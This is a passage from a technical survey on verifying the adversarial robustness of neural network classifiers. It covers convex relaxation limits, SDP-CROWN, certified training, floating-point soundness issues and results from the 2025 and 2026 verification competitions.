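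The pool's excess was also low, between 2.1% and 3.1%, on the three networks with Marro and Lombardi's smallest CIFAR10 architecture. Selection does not explain these figures, because the solver finished every image. These networks have fewer than 2,000 parameters and classify only 32% to 48% of clean images correctly.

Researchers also choose networks that verifiers can handle. Marro and Lombardi spent about four months looking for architectures that combined reasonable accuracy with exact solutions. How a network is trained matters as much as its size. Tjeng and colleagues settled all but 0.31% of images at one radius on a CIFAR10 network with 107,496 ReLUs, but the network had been trained for certification, and only about 1,900 ReLUs were undecided on an average image. On two MNIST networks with identical architectures, their solver averaged 3.5 seconds per image after training for certification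 and 136 seconds after adversarial training.

Few exact distances are known for networks trained in other ways. Bosman and colleagues extended their study to convolutional networks for CIFAR10 and traffic signs, using α,β-CROWN on a GPU, but complete verification still took too much computation to give dependable distributions. The average attack excess on large networks is therefore unknown and could differ considerably from the few percent that a good pool achieves on small ones.

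If a verifier can solve a reasonable sample of images, its results can help calibrate attacks on other images. Marro and Lombardi fitted a straight line that uses the pool's distance to predict a value below the exact distance for 99% of images. On held-out images, the exact distance fell below the line 0.9% to 1.3% of the time for 35 of the 36 combinations of network and attack settings, and 4.1% of the time for the other. Such a line gives a statistical lower estimate of ε* without a proof for each image, but it is reliable only for images similar to those the verifier solved.

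## How far certified bounds fall below the true minimum

On small networks, a good pool of attacks gives an upper bound within a few percent of ε*. The lower bounds from fast verifiers are usually much further from it. Salman and colleagues computed the best certified bounds possible when relaxing one ReLU at a time, and attack bounds on the same networks were 1.5 to 5 times as large. Most of that ratio is probably certificate shortfall, ε*/ε_C, which no attack can reduce. A verifier can reduce it with a tighter relaxation or by splitting the problem into cases, and suitable training can make it small from the start.

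### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman and colleagues define the optimal layer-wise relaxation as the tightest convex relaxation of each nonlinear step on its own. It is the region between the greatest convex function below the step's graph and the smallest concave function above it, which is the triangle for a ReLU. Even when each step's relaxation is optimal, the relaxation of the whole network can be loose. CROWN, DeepPoly and Wong and Kolter's method all relax one step at a time. Under a limit called the convex relaxation barrier, none of them can give a tighter bound than a linear program over the triangles when the neuron bounds l and u also come from such linear programs.

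Another approach keeps every ReLU exact and relaxes the equations between neurons instead. It uses Lagrangian duality, which drops each equation and adds a price for violating it to the objective. Any choice of prices gives a valid lower bound on the margin, and the verifier looks for the prices that give the highest one. For the one-input network, with separate inputs z1 and z2 for the two units, the objective is

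1 − 3·ReLU(z1) + 2·ReLU(z2) + μ1(z1 − x) + μ2(z2 − x),

where x, z1 and z2 each range freely from −ε to ε. The best prices are μ1 = 1.5 and μ2 = −1.5. The terms in x then cancel, the first unit contributes at least −1.5ε and the second at least 0, so the bound is 1 − 1.5ε.

The triangles gave the same bound, and Salman and colleagues prove that the two methods always agree for ReLU networks. Once Lagrange multipliers replace the equations, each ReLU can be handled separately by minimising a linear function over its graph. The minimum over the triangle is the same because it occurs at a corner, and all three corners lie on the graph. Both methods lose the information that z1 and z2 are equal.

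To measure the barrier, Salman and colleagues spent more than 22 CPU-years solving the linear programs exactly for MNIST and CIFAR10 networks with ordinary and robust training. The results were only slightly better than Wong and Kolter's much faster bounds. They also compared estimates of the robust error, the share of test images with an adversarial example within a fixed radius. PGD gives a lower limit on this share, and failed proofs give an upper limit. The optimal relaxation did not bring the upper limit much closer to PGD's result, or to the exact error where a MIP solver could compute it, and the gap to the exact error cannot be due to a weak attack.

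The ratios of 1.5 to 5 are partly due to the attack overestimating the minimum distance. If PGD's distances were 11% to 19% above the minimum, as in Marro and Lombardi's tests, the true minimum would be about 1.3 to 4.5 times the certified bound. PGD may do worse on larger networks, but even if its distances were 1.28 times the minimum, the median that Wu and colleagues' reductions imply for AutoAttack, the upper end of that range would still be 3.9.

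The shortfall can also differ between networks that compute the same function. Kaulen and colleagues describe a competition benchmark built with ReluSplitter, a program that rewrites a network to make it harder to verify without changing the function it computes. It makes ReLUs that stay active or inactive throughout the ball able to switch, so more ReLUs need the triangle relaxation.

### Relaxing over several inputs of a neuron

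The triangle bounds a ReLU's output using only the weighted sum z, not the individual inputs that make up z. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson et al., 2020) gives the tightest convex relaxation of one neuron over all its inputs, when each input has its own lower and upper bound.

For example, let h = ReLU(x1 + x2), with both inputs between −1 and 1. The triangle relaxation gives h ≤ (x1 + x2 + 2)/2. At x1 = 1 and x2 = −1, the true output is 0, but this inequality allows h to be as large as 1. The new relaxation replaces it with two inequalities, h ≤ x1 + 1 and h ≤ x2 + 1, and the second forces h to be 0 at this point.

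This can tighten the bound on a whole network. If a second unit computes ReLU(x1 − x2), the two outputs add up to at most 2, but the triangles allow a total of 3. The new inequalities limit the first output to 1 + x2 and the second to 1 − x2, so their total is at most 2, which matches the true maximum.

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues prove that the difference between the triangle relaxation and the tightest convex relaxation of a single ReLU neuron can grow in proportion to the number of inputs. For example, suppose a neuron has 100 inputs between −1 and 1, all with weight 1. When half the inputs are at 1 and half are at −1, the triangle relaxation allows an output of 50, while the true output is 0.

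The full description may need up to 1,260 inequalities with 10 inputs, and about 5 × 10³⁰ with 100. A solver can avoid listing them all by solving the relaxation with a few, finding the inequality that the solution violates most, adding it and solving again. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues show that finding this inequality takes time proportional to the number of inputs.

Two verifiers use this result: OptC2V, which solves linear programs, and FastC2V, which uses faster bound propagation. In the paper's tests, FastC2V did better than an exact linear program over the triangle relaxations, so it overcame the convex relaxation barrier without relaxing several neurons together.

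### Relaxing groups of neurons

Each ReLU in the one-input network has a single input, so the relaxation over several inputs is the same as the triangle relaxation, but relaxing both ReLUs jointly made the bound exact. The k-ReLU approach extends this to groups of k ReLUs by relaxing the set of inputs and outputs that each group can produce together.

A group helps only if its units share information that the separate relaxations lose. Larger groups also require more computation, since k undecided ReLUs can have up to 2^k activation patterns. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues compared their methods with kPoly, a verifier that uses such groups, and found them competitive, in several cases certifying more images with less computation. The two approaches recover different information, so neither is always tighter.

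### Semidefinite bounds for l2 perturbations

Bound propagation is especially loose for perturbations limited in l2 norm. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces this to a step that replaces the l2 ball of radius ρ with the box around it. In the ball, a large change to one input leaves less room for changes to the others. The box lets every input change by ρ at once, so with n inputs its corners are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. A CIFAR10 image has 3,072 input values, so the corners are about 55 times as far away.

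A semidefinite relaxation can represent the shared limit because it also stores products of neuron values. But an ordinary semidefinite relaxation needs about n² numbers for a layer of n neurons, and its solving time grows roughly as n³. Chiu and colleagues say these methods are impractical above about 10,000 neurons.

SDP-CROWN uses the semidefinite relaxation only to correct the constant in each linear bound. Suppose 100 ReLUs each receive one input, and the inputs lie in an l2 ball of radius 1 around 0. The sum of the outputs is at most 10, which occurs when every input is 0.1. The box allows each input to range from −1 to 1, so the triangles give

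sum of outputs ≤ 50 + ½·(sum of inputs).

The sum of the inputs is at most 10 in the ball, so the bound is 55. SDP-CROWN keeps the slope of ½ and lowers the constant from 50 to 5. The resulting relaxation is valid throughout the ball and gives a bound of 10, the exact maximum. SDP-CROWN adds one parameter per layer, which the verifier adjusts together with the slopes.

Chiu and colleagues tested it on a CIFAR10 network with about 65,000 neurons. Verified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust:

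| Method | Verified accuracy in l2 |
|---|---|
| α-CROWN (optimised slopes) | 2.5% |
| β-CROWN (with splitting) | 5.0% |
| BICCOS (with splitting and extra constraints) | 6.0% |
| Product of the layers' maximum stretch factors | 47.5% |
| SDP-CROWN | 63.5% |

The fourth method just multiplies together the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a change, yet it did far better than the three elaborate verifiers. The gap between attacks and α-CROWN on this network was therefore mostly due to a loose certificate, though nearly all of it could have been mistaken for a sign of weak attacks. SDP-CROWN took 73 seconds per image, while the slowest of the three verifiers took 289.

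This correction does not help with l∞ perturbations, since the l∞ ball is already a box. A full semidefinite relaxation may still be tighter than the triangle relaxation for these perturbations, although both gave 1 − 1.5ε on the one-input network.

### Splitting and clipping

Given enough time, splitting removes the shortfall completely, and it nearly did so on Bosman and colleagues' small MNIST networks. On larger networks, it removes only part of the shortfall within the time limit. One benchmark in the 2025 verification competition used two CIFAR-100 networks and excluded every image that plain CROWN could prove robust. Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN proved 100 of the 200 remaining cases and refuted 29, with a limit of 100 seconds each. Splitting accounts for only some of these proofs, because α,β-CROWN also optimises slopes and adds other constraints. In Chiu and colleagues'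 l2 test, where the initial relaxation was very loose, splitting raised the verified accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points.

A recent addition to α,β-CROWN, Clip-and-Verify, discards parts of a region that contain no counterexample and tightens the neuron bounds on the rest. The one-input network at ε = 0.8 shows why this can help. Bound propagation with slopes of 1 and 0 for the second unit gives

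f ≥ −0.2 + 0.5x and f ≥ −0.2 − 1.5x.

Neither bound alone proves robustness over the whole ball, but the first is positive for x above 0.4 and the second for x below about −0.13, so any counterexample must lie between these values. The triangle relaxations for this smaller interval give a margin of at least 0.6, which completes the proof without a split. Kaulen and colleagues reproduce a description in which α,β-CROWN's developers say the method cut both problem size and running time by over 50% when verifying the stability of neural controllers.

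### Training for verifiability

The shortfall depends heavily on how the network was trained. In Zhang and colleagues' 2022 tests, two CIFAR10 networks trained for certification left 0 and 1 hard instances, while six adversarially trained networks left between 47 and 1,207. Training for certification includes a relaxed bound in the objective, so it favours weights that make the relaxation tight as well as weights that make the network robust.

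More recent networks trained this way are not always easy to verify. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for six of them. α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network:

| Dataset and l∞ radius | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
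| CIFAR10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Of the 60,000 cases, 2,994 timed out. At radius 2/255, the wide network had the most timeouts, and they make it impossible to tell which of the two CIFAR10 networks is more robust. If every unresolved image were robust, the wide network's robust accuracy would be 74.6% and the other's 72.6%. If none were, the wide network's would be 60.3% and the other's 66.0%.

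The wide network's timeout rate is slightly higher than the 12% share of hard instances at the same radius on Zhang and colleagues' hardest adversarially trained network. But the verifier had proved only 9% of images robust on that network. Certified training can therefore greatly increase the number of proofs and still leave many images unresolved. The networks trained for radius 8/255 had few timeouts but much lower clean accuracy.

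Training can also target the relaxation's errors directly. Zhu and colleagues (2020) proposed regularisers, extra terms in the training objective, that push the solution of the relaxed problem towards a real computation of the network. If the solution is a real computation, its margin is the network's true minimum, so the bound is exact.

On the one-input network, the relaxed optimum is x = 0, h1 = ε/2, h2 = 0, where the first unit has an error of ε/2. A penalty on this error would favour smaller opposing weights. Changing the weights from −3 and +2 to −1.8 and +0.8 does not change the function, but it moves the relaxed optimum to x = h1 = h2 = ε. The network actually computes these values, with margin 1 − ε, so the certified bound rises from 2/3 to 1. The relaxation becomes exact even though the weights still partly cancel.

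### What a tighter relaxation does for an attack

A tighter relaxation can also help a search for adversarial examples, because it removes spurious solutions from the search space. In the one-input network at ε = 1.3, with f ≤ 0 as a constraint, the real adversarial inputs lie between 1 and 1.3. The triangle relaxation allows x to range from about −0.63 to 1.3, and less than a sixth of that range is adversarial. Relaxing both units jointly restricts x to between 0.7 and 1.3, and half of that range is adversarial. A solver that minimises the relaxed margin then returns the adversarial input x = 1.3, whereas under the triangle relaxation it returns the clean input.

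DeepSoI could use such a relaxation without changing its guarantee. A verifier could also discard more regions early and spend the saved time on the rest. Zhang and colleagues' attack chooses regions by their relaxed bounds, so it might choose better if fewer low bounds came from spurious points.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how long each solve takes. DeepSoI solves a linear program for every label it flips, so if a tighter relaxation makes each one twice as slow, the search must finish in half as many flips to take the same total time. The relaxation over several inputs adds a quick check per neuron, but each new inequality makes the next linear program larger. Semidefinite programs are far slower, at about 200 seconds each in Awasthi and colleagues' tests. An attack could hardly solve one at every step, though it might use one to choose a starting point.

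A tighter bound also does not guarantee a better candidate, as seen earlier with the slopes in bound propagation. Tightening helps most when it removes spurious points and keeps the other information in the solution, but an adjustment may raise the bound without doing either.

### Rounding errors and false certificates

A certificate usually applies to a network that computes in exact arithmetic, but deployed networks round their numbers. In exact arithmetic, the one-input network is robust within radius 1 − 10⁻⁸, since the margin there is at least 10⁻⁸. But 32-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds the input 1 − 10⁻⁸ to 1, where the computed margin is 0, so the deployed network fails on an input that the proof covers, even though the proof is correct.

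Rounding errors in the verifier's own calculations can also make it accept a false proof, by raising a lower bound from slightly below 0 to slightly above it. Always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up can prevent this, but it slows the verifier down. PyRAT, which came third in the 2025 and 2026 competitions, has a mode for ordinary processors that accounts for floating-point errors. α,β-CROWN can use 32-bit or 64-bit numbers.

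In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues found that the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine but not on another. They therefore scored the results twice, once with no tolerance and once accepting counterexamples that missed the limit by up to 10⁻⁶. With the tolerance, the number of incorrect results rose from 2 to 20 for CORA, from 0 to 19 for NNV and from 5 to 17 for NeuralSAT. α,β-CROWN had none under either rule.

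Some of these errors were probably not due to rounding. The SoundnessBench benchmark had 50 cases with hidden counterexamples that standard attacks struggle to find. α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in all 50, but NeuralSAT reported proofs for 12 and CORA for 18. The benchmark's designers consider any such proof a likely sign of a bug. On the 200 CIFAR-100 cases, NNV reported 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN reported 29 counterexamples, so the two tools conflict on at least 19 cases. NNV has a mode for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the conflict.

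A false certificate makes the shortfall look smaller, and can put the certified bound ε_C above the true minimum ε*. A strong attack is a useful check, because a valid adversarial example inside the certified radius disproves the certificate.

In 2026 the organisers changed the rules again, requiring a submitted input to lie exactly within its limits. Ladner and colleagues explain that applying a tolerance to those limits can turn a robust case into one with a counterexample. If the network's output, computed in a fixed software environment, misses the required value by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool still earns full points, but the counterexample does not count against another tool's proof. The fixed environment makes the scoring reproducible, although a different one could give a different answer in borderline cases.

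### What current verifiers can settle

α,β-CROWN won both the 2025 and the 2026 competition. The table shows its 2025 results under the strict rule. "Open" cases are those in which it neither proved the property nor found a counterexample within the time limit. The regular benchmarks are those that at least half of the participants voted to include, and the extended ones had fewer votes.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Cases | Proved | Refuted | Open |
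|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Fully connected image classifiers | 0.6–1.1 million | 180 | 22 | 131 | 27 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 17 | 1 | 0 |
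| All 16 regular benchmarks | | 2,699 | 1,493 | 1,082 | 124 |
| All 9 extended benchmarks | | 749 | 491 | 115 | 143 |

On the regular benchmarks, α,β-CROWN proved 55% of the cases, refuted 40% and left 5% unresolved. On the extended benchmarks, it proved 66%, refuted 15% and left 19% unresolved. The unresolved share was low on the regular benchmarks in large part because 40% of the cases came from sentence classifiers with only 30 inputs each. Three image benchmarks accounted for 123 of the 124 unresolved regular cases, and more than a third of the CIFAR-100 cases were unresolved.

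These shares do not apply to randomly chosen images, because the designers of several benchmarks removed cases that a simple method could settle. For the vision transformers, they excluded images that plain bound propagation could prove robust and images that PGD could break with 1,000 restarts. The 75 open cases there are hard instances in Zhang and colleagues' sense, and a stronger attack might still break some of them.

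The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN settled every VGG-16 case, although that network has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers. Some of the VGG-16 cases allow changes to only a few pixels, which leaves most ReLUs fixed. The transformers contain operations that are harder to relax than a ReLU.

The 2026 competition had 3,618 cases on 553 networks, again with up to 138 million parameters. Vibecheck, which its developers built over two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool, came second. It combines bound propagation, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound on a GPU. The organisers added a verifier, SuperSimple, which runs PGD and then α-CROWN without splitting. Any benchmark that SuperSimple almost completely solves is too easy to show further progress in reducing the shortfall.
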